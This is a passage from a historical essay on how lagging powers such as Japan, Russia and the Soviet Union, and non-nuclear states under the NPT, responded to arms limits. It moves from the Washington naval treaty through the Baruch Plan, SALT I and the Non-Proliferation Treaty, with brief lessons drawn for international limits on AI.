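Paine thinks the reforms worked because they left Western governments with no excuse for keeping the old system. Britain also had a strategic motive, since Russia had begun building the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1891, which would soon let it move troops to the Pacific. Japanese strength alone doesn't explain Britain's decision, because Britain signed before Japan had won a modern war. Japan could address the Western powers' objections to its laws by changing them, whereas the Black Sea clauses gave Russia no way to earn its release. Even so, Japan took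 36 years to secure a treaty ending the consular courts and 53 to regain control of its tariffs. China, which hoped for the same exchange, waited until 1943.

### The Triple Intervention and the alliance with Britain

Nine days after signing the British treaty, Japan opened fire on China. It won the war and gained Taiwan, the Pescadores islands and the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria, which included the naval base of Port Arthur. Six days after the peace treaty, Russia, Germany and France "advised" Japan to give the peninsula back. Japan had no ally and could not fight all three, so it returned the peninsula in exchange for a larger indemnity. In 1898 Russia leased Port Arthur.

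Japanese leaders responded to this Triple Intervention by building up the army and navy and looking for an ally. In the alliance of 1902, Britain promised to stay neutral if Japan fought one power over its interests in East Asia, and to fight alongside Japan if a second power joined the other side. Paine sees the alliance as a way to isolate Russia, because France would hesitate to help Russia if that meant fighting Britain.

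Japan was a party to its alliance with Britain, whereas the Sultan had no right to invoke the three-power treaty of 1856. Anyone could see whether a second power had entered a war, which was the condition for British military help. Britain also had its own reasons to contain Russia.

The guarantee did not make Japan more restrained. Paine describes the alliance's first five-year term as a window of opportunity that the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway threatened to close. Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904 and won the war the next year. Japan feared the kind of rapid shift in power that Powell describes, and the alliance made it safer for Japan to fight before the shift came.

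### How Japan came to accept the smaller fleet

By 1921 Japan's main rival was the United States. Japan had an "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, none more than eight years old, while the United States planned a navy "second to none" (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). Armaments took 47.8 per cent of the Japanese government's spending in 1920, according to *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh 2025).

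The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that everyone stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap all those under construction. This would leave the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. According to Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the ratio became the standard for the rest of the delegates' debate. Britain accepted parity with the United States because it feared coming third in an unlimited naval race.

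Japan's naval experts asked for a 10:10:7 ratio because they assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. An American fleet of 10 would be only 43 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet of 7, but 67 per cent stronger than a fleet of 6. American planners made much the same calculation, so they insisted on 6.

Two unrelated admirals named Kato led the argument on the Japanese side. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, the senior naval adviser, regarded 70 per cent as the least Japan could accept and the American plan as an outrage. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, agreed that the 70 per cent minimum was reasonable in purely naval terms. But he pointed out that only the United States could lend Japan the money for a war, and that Japan was already struggling to pay for the eight-eight plan and could not keep up if the Americans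 expanded further.

A treaty that locks in a gap harms a state that expects to close it, but Kato Tomosaburo expected the gap to widen. He therefore thought a freeze at 60 per cent was better than the 50 or 40 per cent that Japan might have reached after ten years of racing.

Kato Tomosaburo still had to win support for the treaty at home. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records what an American diplomat found in 1936 in the unpublished minutes of the talks. On 2 December 1921 Kato told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he did not want to argue over technical points, and asked for help with "how he could justify himself to his own people". He also had to explain why Japan should scrap the battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans counted as unfinished although she had just joined the fleet. He then suggested that the United States stop adding to its fortifications and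 naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and that Japan do the same in Taiwan and some smaller islands.

He presented the freeze as his own idea, but Tokyo had authorised it on 28 November, when it cabled him to fall back to 6.5 and, if necessary, to 6 in return for at least a freeze on Pacific defences. American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading these cables, and the U.S. Army reports that they deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The NSA credits them with showing that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were demanding. In Fearon's terms, Hughes could tell that Japan was bluffing.

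Hughes had suggested a weaker rule that would let either side build new fortifications but let the other then cancel the whole treaty. He eventually agreed to a mutual freeze, which became Article XIX, as part of a package with the ratio and a four-power pact to respect one another's Pacific islands. The freeze did not cover Hawaii. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes gave up little, because he rightly believed that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

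The delegates settled the *Mutsu* dispute in mid-December. Japan kept the ship, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, which kept the ratio roughly intact. The powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. EBSCO gives the tonnage limits and the maximum size of 35,000 tons for a new ship, from which the last column follows:

| Country | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Ships of maximum size |
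|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 |

A 70 per cent ratio would have given Japan 367,500 tons, so the quarrel was over 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships.

### Fifteen battleships against nine

If the United States sent all 15 of its battleships to fight Japan's nine off the Japanese coast, it would have 1.67 times Japan's strength, more than the 1.5 times that both navies thought an attacker needed. If two of the 15 were in dock or guarding the Atlantic, the American advantage would fall to 1.44. Keeping two American ships away would therefore help Japan about as much as raising its fleet to 70 per cent of the American one, which would have cut the advantage to 1.43.

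The fortification freeze made it likely that more than two of every five American capital ships would be missing from a battle near Japan. Hawaii is over 3,000 nautical miles from Japan. With no major base further west, the American fleet would have to carry its own fuel and send any damaged battleship back across the ocean, while Japanese ships could be repaired at home. The National Interest concludes that the treaty gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite the lower ratio. An AI ratio modelled on the naval one would need some equivalent of that distance to protect the side with the smaller share.

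The arrangement also eased the security dilemma in the way Jervis later recommended. Neither fleet could easily attack the other in its home waters, and Hughes distinguished between a naval base, which could support an attack, and fortifications meant only for defence. But the arrangement left the places in between exposed, above all the Philippines, which the United States could hardly defend.

The Washington treaty is stronger evidence than any of the Ottoman or Qing cases against the view that competition rules out binding limits. Japan believed its survival depended on its navy, yet it accepted a lower cap than its main rival without having lost a war, and broadly kept to it for more than a decade. But Kato Tomosaburo doubted that Japan could afford to build more, so the treaty mostly forbade construction that Japan could not have carried out anyway. Battleships take years to build in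 large, visible yards, so the parties could monitor each other through attachés and newspapers, without inspectors. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, and all three navies began competing to build those instead.

### The split in the navy and the London treaty

Japan lost its only ally at the conference. The United States disliked the Anglo-Japanese alliance, and the four-power pact that replaced it promised only consultation. In a lecture published in 1992, the historian Ian Nish describes Japan's isolation from then until it signed a pact with Germany in 1936. The loss was probably more political than military. Russia and Germany were no longer threats at sea, and since 1911 the alliance had in practice not covered a war with the United States. But the alliance had been the clearest sign that a great power accepted Japan as an equal.

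In 1919 the United States and the British Empire blocked a Japanese proposal to write racial equality into the League of Nations covenant, and in 1924 Congress banned immigration from Japan. Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijuro thought further protests would only inflame opinion in Japan and the United States, and Japan stayed in the treaty.

The navy had meanwhile divided into a "treaty faction", based in the Navy Ministry, and a "fleet faction" around Kato Kanji in the Naval General Staff. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) traces their conflict through Japanese naval records. Kato Tomosaburo had the prestige to overrule his critics, but he died in 1923 while prime minister. That year the government revised its defence policy, dropped his principle of avoiding war with the United States, and cited American racial prejudice as one reason conflict was likely. But the fleet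 faction was still a minority in 1928, when the navy's research committee reported that most of the navy thought the Washington system had benefited Japan.

At the 1930 London conference, the powers extended limits to smaller warships. Japan again sought 70 per cent and got just under that overall, with 60 per cent in heavy cruisers and equality in submarines. According to a newspaper report relayed in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, Kato Kanji told the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, in March that the heavy-cruiser ratio was too low and that Japan would be unable to build new submarines before 1936. Hamaguchi signed anyway. The fleet faction accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces by overriding the Naval General Staff.

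In June a crowd at Tokyo Station welcomed the negotiators home with shouts of "Banzai". In November a right-wing extremist shot Hamaguchi at the same station, and he died of the wound the next year. Yardley's 1931 book revealed how Americans had read Japan's cables in 1921, and it sold widely in Japan.

During the Depression of 1930–31, many Japanese lost faith in the governing parties, which had cut spending and returned to the gold standard. In September 1931 army officers seized Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* records that Washington responded by warning that Japan's breach of the treaty protecting China might release the United States from Article XIX. Young naval officers and army cadets murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in May 1932 and received light sentences. In March 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving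 the League of Nations, and over the next year the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced moderate senior officers to retire.

In October 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for all three navies. Its ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, who had negotiated the ratio Japan accepted in 1930, rejected even a side promise not to build up to that ceiling, calling it a disguised continuation of the ratio. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and both that treaty and the 1930 London treaty expired at the end of 1936.

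### Why Japan left

Matsudaira blamed resentment of the ratio, which he traced to the American immigration law. President Roosevelt called the references to that law a "smoke screen". Two theories of status lend Matsudaira some support. Steven Ward argues that a rising power turns against the international order once it seems that others will never accept it as an equal. Rohan Mukherjee argues that it does so when the great powers' institutions are closed and unfair. Oh, who reports both arguments, objects that the worst humiliations came in 1919 and 1924, while Japan kept accepting limits until 1930. Japan's share had also risen by the time it left.

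The United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so Japan's actual position was better than its legal one. The ratio became less comfortable for Japan in practice after Congress authorised building up to the limits in March 1934. If the ratio is why the treaty ended, a limit that fixes a gap should include planned increases for the side that is behind, and the side that is ahead should expect trouble when it starts using its full allowance. But Japan received an increase in 1930, and it did not satisfy the ratio's strongest opponents.

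Oh's own explanation is domestic. Until 1930, most civilian and naval leaders thought that standing among the great powers and sound finances were worth having fewer ships, and the share of spending on armaments fell to 28.4 per cent. The Depression discredited those leaders and their programme. The timing supports Oh better than it supports the status theories, but his evidence comes from only one country. The collapse of a consensus is also hard to distinguish from the change in policy it is supposed to explain.

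Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, also looks inside the government, but thinks the navy was doing its job. In his view, the treaty did endanger national security by the mid-1930s, so naval officers were right to oppose it. The failure was that civilians could not overrule them, because of institutional weaknesses dating back to the early Meiji era. The reforms that had helped Japan escape its unequal treaties thus left it with a cabinet that could sign an arms limit but could not make the armed forces accept it.

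If domestic politics ended the treaty, better terms might not have saved it, though foreign governments could still have helped Japan's moderates. Hughes did so in 1921 by agreeing to freeze Pacific fortifications and letting Japan keep the battleship *Mutsu*, concessions that Kato Tomosaburo could show the public. Congress weakened the moderates in 1924 by barring Japanese immigration, an issue unrelated to naval limits.

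Expansion in China explains why a fleet that was adequate in 1922 seemed inadequate in 1934, which neither of these accounts does. Nine battleships close to home could protect Japan, but not a growing empire on the mainland against American and British opposition. In 1934 Matsudaira suggested that the United States and Japan recognise each other's control of the eastern and western Pacific. On this reading, a limit that locks in a gap lasts only while the state that is behind mainly wants to be safe at home, so the underlying disputes need to be settled as well.

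Expansion and domestic politics together explain Japan's break with the naval limits better than the naval ratio does. The two were closely connected, since the army took Manchuria in defiance of the cabinet, and public approval then weakened the cabinet further. Resentment of the ratio probably helped the fleet faction win, but Japan had accepted the ratio while its government wanted good relations with Washington.

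By leaving the naval treaties, Japan also lost the terms that had protected it. In 1936 Britain proposed renewing the freeze on fortifications as a separate agreement, which Japan also wanted. American officials refused, because they had granted the freeze as part of a larger settlement that Japan had abandoned. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent, and Japan faced the building race that Kato Tomosaburo had said it could not win.

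## Russia and the Soviet Union: proposing, refusing and accepting limits

Japan signed a naval limit while it was behind, which counts against the idea that a state accepts limits only once it has caught up. Russia provides a longer test of that idea because it trailed the leading military powers from the 1890s to the 1960s. In those years its governments proposed limits more often than they accepted them.

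### The Tsar's peace conference

On 24 August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, surprised the ambassadors in St Petersburg by inviting their governments, in the name of Tsar Nicholas II, to a conference on armaments. Germany and France had just paid for new field artillery, and Russia and Austria-Hungary faced the same expense. *New Light on the Peace Conference*, a 1907 article in the Wairarapa Age, traces the idea to a paper by the war minister, General Kuropatkin, which Muraviev took to the finance minister, Sergei Witte. EBSCO instead credits Witte, who hoped that a ten-year moratorium would bring the leading powers down to Russia's level.

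A moratorium would not quite have done that, because Germany and France would have kept their new guns. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, points out that Russia wanted only to stop armaments growing, without upsetting the balance of power. According to *Hague Conferences*, Russia proposed to freeze the size and budgets of armed forces and ban weapons more advanced than those already in use. It would have kept its very large army and avoided paying for the next generation of weapons. Kato Tomosaburo reasoned similarly in 1921, preferring a fixed gap to one he expected to widen.

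At The Hague in 1899, Russia's delegates proposed a five-year freeze on peacetime armies and military budgets that would exclude colonial troops. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that taxes were not crushing the German people. He also objected that a cap on soldiers ignored railways, schooling and length of service, which mattered just as much to an army's strength. His second objection was sound, since Russia was building railways with French loans and could have grown much stronger within the freeze.

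Germany opposed the freeze most bluntly, but hardly anyone wanted it. *Hague Conferences* includes Russia among the governments unwilling to take concrete steps. According to 239 Days, a history website, many delegates suspected that Russia had called the conference out of fear, because it could not afford rapid-fire guns while expanding in the Far East. The conference set up a court of arbitration and banned a few weapons, such as shells designed to spread poison gas, but it put no limit on armies or budgets. Within a few years Russia had bought rapid-fire guns.

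### Ten years to catch up

Stalin gave perhaps the clearest statement of a defensive modernizer's fear in a speech to factory managers on 4 February 1931. Some of them had asked whether industrialisation could slow down. Stalin (1931), in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, answered that "those who fall behind get beaten". He named the Mongol khans, the Swedish feudal lords, the British and French capitalists and the Japanese barons among those who had beaten old Russia for its backwardness. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had to catch up in ten.

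The first five-year plan was then in its third year. Industrial output had grown by 25 per cent in 1930, against a target of 31 to 32 per cent, and Stalin now asked for 45 per cent in a single year. Industry fell far short. The government paid for imported machinery partly with grain taken from newly collectivised farms, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33. In his January 1933 report, Stalin (1933) blamed part of the plan's shortfall on tension in the Far East, where Japan had seized Manchuria, which he said had forced the government to switch factories to making weapons.

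Fear was not Stalin's only motive. In his 1931 speech he ranked the Soviet Union's duty to the workers of the world above its duty to its own workers. But his fear was well founded, since Germany invaded a little over ten years later.

While it was arming, the Soviet Union proposed that all countries disarm. In November 1927 Maxim Litvinov, its delegate at League of Nations talks in Geneva, called for the abolition of all armies, navies and air forces within four years. When the other governments refused, he proposed partial cuts, with the largest armies cutting the most. In 1928 a congress of the Communist International, the Moscow-led association of communist parties, said openly that no communist had expected capitalist governments to agree, and that the purpose was to expose them. Meanwhile, German pilots were training at a Soviet airfield in breach of the peace treaty that had disarmed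 Germany.

These proposals were mostly propaganda, but Moscow probably would have welcomed some reductions, because the Soviet Union had little modern industry and many enemies and would have gained from general disarmament. Moscow also lost nothing when other governments refused.

### What the Baruch Plan asked for

After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, the Soviet Union was behind in a weapon that could destroy its cities. In January 1946 the new United Nations set up a commission to bring atomic energy under international control. An American panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer then proposed a radical scheme in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would have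 all of them if the scheme collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch objected to being a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. In the version he gave the commission on 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would manage or own all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The five great powers could normally veto action by the UN Security Council, but under the plan none could use its veto to protect a violator.

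Baruch left the exact stages to later negotiation, but his speech implies roughly this order:

| Stage | Soviet Union gives up | United States gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Countries adopt a charter | Its veto over punishments | Its veto over punishments, and enough information to explain the plan |
| The authority surveys uranium and thorium | Secrecy about its deposits and, through inspection, its facilities | Technical information the authority needs for its work |
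| The authority takes over dangerous plants | Any chance of building its own bomb | National control of its plants, step by step |
| Control is fully working | Nothing more | Bomb-making, its existing bombs and its remaining secrets |

American officials never set a date for the last stage. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, notes that the letter accompanying the Acheson–Lilienthal report left open how long the United States would keep making bombs. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. That same month the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process.

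The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order on 19 June. He proposed that states first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. A committee would then study ways to check compliance. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it obscured the basic issue of inspection (Smith 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

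Each government was asking the other to go first. With the payoffs of the earlier game, going first beats racing only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow, and neither Truman nor Stalin trusted the other that much in 1946.

The order of the stages in the American plan also carried a military risk for Moscow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a "hidden U.S. veto" in this sequence, because the United States could learn about Soviet resources and then abandon the process while losing little itself. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw this at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the plan required it to show both at once.

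Inspectors' findings could also have helped the United States attack the Soviet Union. In the late 1940s, American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet atomic sites, and several generals favoured a preventive war. Knowing where to drop bombs mattered because the United States had only 13 at the end of 1947. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem with inspections in Iraq.

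### How far American terms explain the failure

On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it was never adopted.

Wu finds that American officials designed the plan to prevent violations and treated its acceptability to Moscow as secondary. Baruch's stand on the veto was especially damaging, because it gave Soviet diplomats an easy reason to object and gained the United States almost nothing. As Wallace and others pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the rest could go to war without the Security Council's permission. In 1947 the Soviet delegation suggested that the control body might decide some matters by majority vote. American negotiators could have asked which matters, but they did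 not pursue the suggestion.

Stalin, however, had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces Soviet policy in late 1946 through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals because they left out international control, and Stalin let him add inspection bodies under the Security Council. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted a coherent alternative that would deny the Americans any political gain from their atomic monopoly, but that doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. The Soviet Union later accepted periodic inspections of declared sites but refused to let inspectors live in the country, and its proposals barely covered secret sites.

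Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the Soviet refusal to Stalin's attachment to sovereignty and his fear of lock-in.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They think clearer and better-informed American policy would probably not have saved the plan, but very different circumstances might have, such as parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made an even bargain easier to find. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

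The American terms are enough to explain why Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan. Stalin's own ambitions would probably have led it to reject a fairer plan too, but this is less certain because nobody offered one. The Baruch Plan is therefore good evidence that a latecomer will refuse a limit that disarms it first, but weak evidence that it will refuse every limit.

American overconfidence made a fairer offer less likely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one US war plan assumed the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced it in September, and the UN suspended the commission's work in November.

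### The test ban of 1963

The Soviet Union was still far behind the United States in nuclear weapons when the two governments agreed on a binding limit. In 1963 the United States had more than six times as many warheads, and several hundred ICBMs to the Soviet Union's about 90. In August that year the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

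American and Soviet negotiators had tried to ban all tests, but could not agree on inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so American officials wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year, while the Americans asked for eight to ten and later came down to seven. Khrushchev, like Stalin, suspected that inspectors would spy. Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the problem, because each side could detect all other kinds of test from outside the other's territory.

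The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a modest counterexample to the claim that a state must catch up before it accepts limits. The treaty didn't cap the number of weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Both had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union therefore gave up little that it needed to catch up. The treaty also reduced radioactive fallout, which frightened people in both countries, and put pressure on states that had not yet tested, above all China, which denounced it.

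### SALT I

The Soviet Union was much less willing to limit the weapons themselves while it was behind. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged him to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused, saying that defensive weapons saved lives. The Soviet Union was then building ICBMs rapidly, and by the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 it had about as many as the United States.

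The two governments signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. This eased the security dilemma that missile defences create. The second agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
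| Most launchers allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Total with the full submarine allowance | 1,710 | 2,358 |

To reach its full submarine allowance, the United States had to retire 54 older missiles and the Soviet Union 210, so each side's total is lower than the sum of its launchers.

The United States accepted the lower numbers because the freeze did not cover long-range bombers or warheads. It had far more of these bombers, and more than twice as many warheads because it had begun to fit several to each missile. Both sides therefore saw the agreement as a roughly balanced trade between unequal forces. But many senators objected to the unequal limits, as Japan's fleet faction had objected to 5:5:3, even though the United States was ahead in bombers and warheads. Congress asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United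 States than for the Soviet Union.

Each government proposed limits on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, that would have favored its own side. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with on-site inspections. It had almost finished its own tests and the Soviet Union had not begun, so under a test ban only the United States would have known how to build them. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed tests, which would have let it learn the technology while the Americans stopped building. Neither accepted the other's proposal. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973, and both countries ended up with thousands of extra warheads.

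SALT I also avoided the inspections that had defeated the earlier proposals. Each government counted the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. This monitoring caught a major violation in 1983, when American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

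### Signing without complying

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, weeks before the Moscow summit. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet leaders expanded their programme after signing. From the early 1970s a network called Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, had scientists develop more dangerous strains of diseases such as plague and anthrax. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

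Part of the motive was the familiar fear of falling behind. Under Stalin, officials had suppressed genetics as a bourgeois science, and Soviet biology had come to lag well behind the West. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses and that the country needed to catch up. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating.

The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action, which was the arrangement Baruch had warned against in 1946. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the biological weapons programme only in 1992. In the earlier game, limiting is never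 the better choice when detection is this unlikely, however much the two sides trust each other.

The Soviet Union had reached rough parity in nuclear missiles when it began this expansion, so parity was not enough to make it keep its agreements. It broadly kept to the launcher limits, which satellites could check, but broke a convention that had no means of verification.

### Whether a state has to catch up first

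The talks of 1967–72 are the best evidence that catching up makes a state more willing to accept limits. Kosygin refused limits while the Soviet Union was behind in missiles, and Leonid Brezhnev signed them once it had caught up. But the timing alone doesn't show that catching up was the cause. By then satellites had also improved, the arms race was a growing burden on the Soviet economy, and China had become a hostile nuclear power on the Soviet border.

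Russian governments also often favored limits when they were behind, as long as the leader would lose more. The Tsar wanted to stop an artillery race he could not afford. Gromyko wanted to abolish atomic weapons when only the United States had them, and Soviet negotiators in 1970 wanted to halt American production of MIRVs while Soviet testing continued. Soviet governments refused limits that would have stopped them from catching up, such as the Baruch Plan and the American proposal to ban MIRV tests. How a limit would affect the gap predicts their responses better than whether they were ahead or behind.

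It does not predict whether they would have kept their word. Leaders nearly always dismissed these proposals as propaganda, sometimes rightly, so nobody found out, though the biological programme is a reason for doubt. The better response to such an offer is probably to ask for terms that both sides can check, as the Americans could have done more seriously in 1947.

Parity may also be a weaker basis for limits on AI than it was for limits on missiles. Once a country has enough missiles to survive an attack and strike back, extra missiles add little, so rivals can stop at roughly equal numbers without much fear. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops being worth having. A state that had caught up in AI might therefore still want to pull ahead, and its rival would know this.

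## Nuclear and ozone treaties: what was offered to states that were behind

Most latecomers cannot bargain as the Soviet Union did, because they have no prospect of matching the leaders. Many have still accepted binding limits. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits nearly every country without nuclear weapons not to build them, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol commits every country to phase out the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

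### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. No later test can change a country's status, so the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states is set in law.

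Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, which the treaty does not require of the five. West German and Japanese firms feared that this difference would give their American competitors an advantage. President Johnson tried to reassure them in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors.

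In return for a pledge by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its members to share equipment and knowledge. This was the most concrete promise, but reactors can also produce material for bombs. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then tightened their export rules, so some states received less technology than they had expected when they signed.

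The promise of disarmament was much vaguer. Members must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline, numbers or penalty. The combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. This seems to have reduced support for the treaty less than one might expect. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) cites research suggesting that American policy on disarmament was not a major factor in whether key countries committed to non-proliferation.

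The Non-Proliferation Treaty's articles contain no promise of protection. In June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union separately declared that they would seek immediate Security Council action to help a non-nuclear member threatened with nuclear weapons, but each of them could veto such action. Real protection came from alliances. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) credits American guarantees, and American nuclear bombs stationed in allied countries, with dissuading allies from building their own during the Cold War. It adds that these guarantees increased American interest in missile defences and in weapons aimed at the other side's nuclear forces. Reassuring allies therefore worsened the security dilemma with Moscow.

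A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also ran for only 25 years at first, which gave hesitant governments some protection against being locked in. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

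### West Germany and South Korea: protection with a threat attached

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, as part of the settlement that let his country rearm and join NATO. His government still sought a share in nuclear weapons, and in 1957–58 it negotiated secretly with France and Italy about developing them together. West Germany did not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until November 1969.

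Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of the years 1954 to 1969, suggests that American protection was not enough to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that Washington also had to threaten to abandon the country militarily. In the earlier game, a security guarantee makes limiting safer, while a threat to withdraw it makes building less attractive.

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme when it lost confidence in American protection. The United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops in 1971. In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported a feeling that most senior defence planners wanted South Korea to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually, and linked this to "increasing doubts about [the] durability of U.S. commitments" (National Security Archive, 2017). President Park Chung Hee authorised a weapons programme later that year. In June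 1975 he told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

South Korea was negotiating to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* describes how the Ford administration pressed Seoul hard, with help from the French and Canadian governments. President Park Chung Hee ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the nuclear weapons programme that December. But *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, which draws on a CIA report, finds that some of the work continued after 1976.

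*In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) finds that Japan and Taiwan also went some way towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American guarantees. Neither they nor South Korea built a bomb. Protection combined with pressure worked, but it required constant attention from the United States and enough influence over suppliers to close off other routes to a bomb.

### What the statistics say about guarantees

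Scholars have also compared protected and unprotected countries across the whole nuclear age. They typically treat each country in each year as one observation and record whether its government was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons. They then test whether countries with a guarantee did so less often, after allowing for factors such as wealth and military rivalries. Gartzke and Kroenig describe the three categories in their introduction to a set of such studies.

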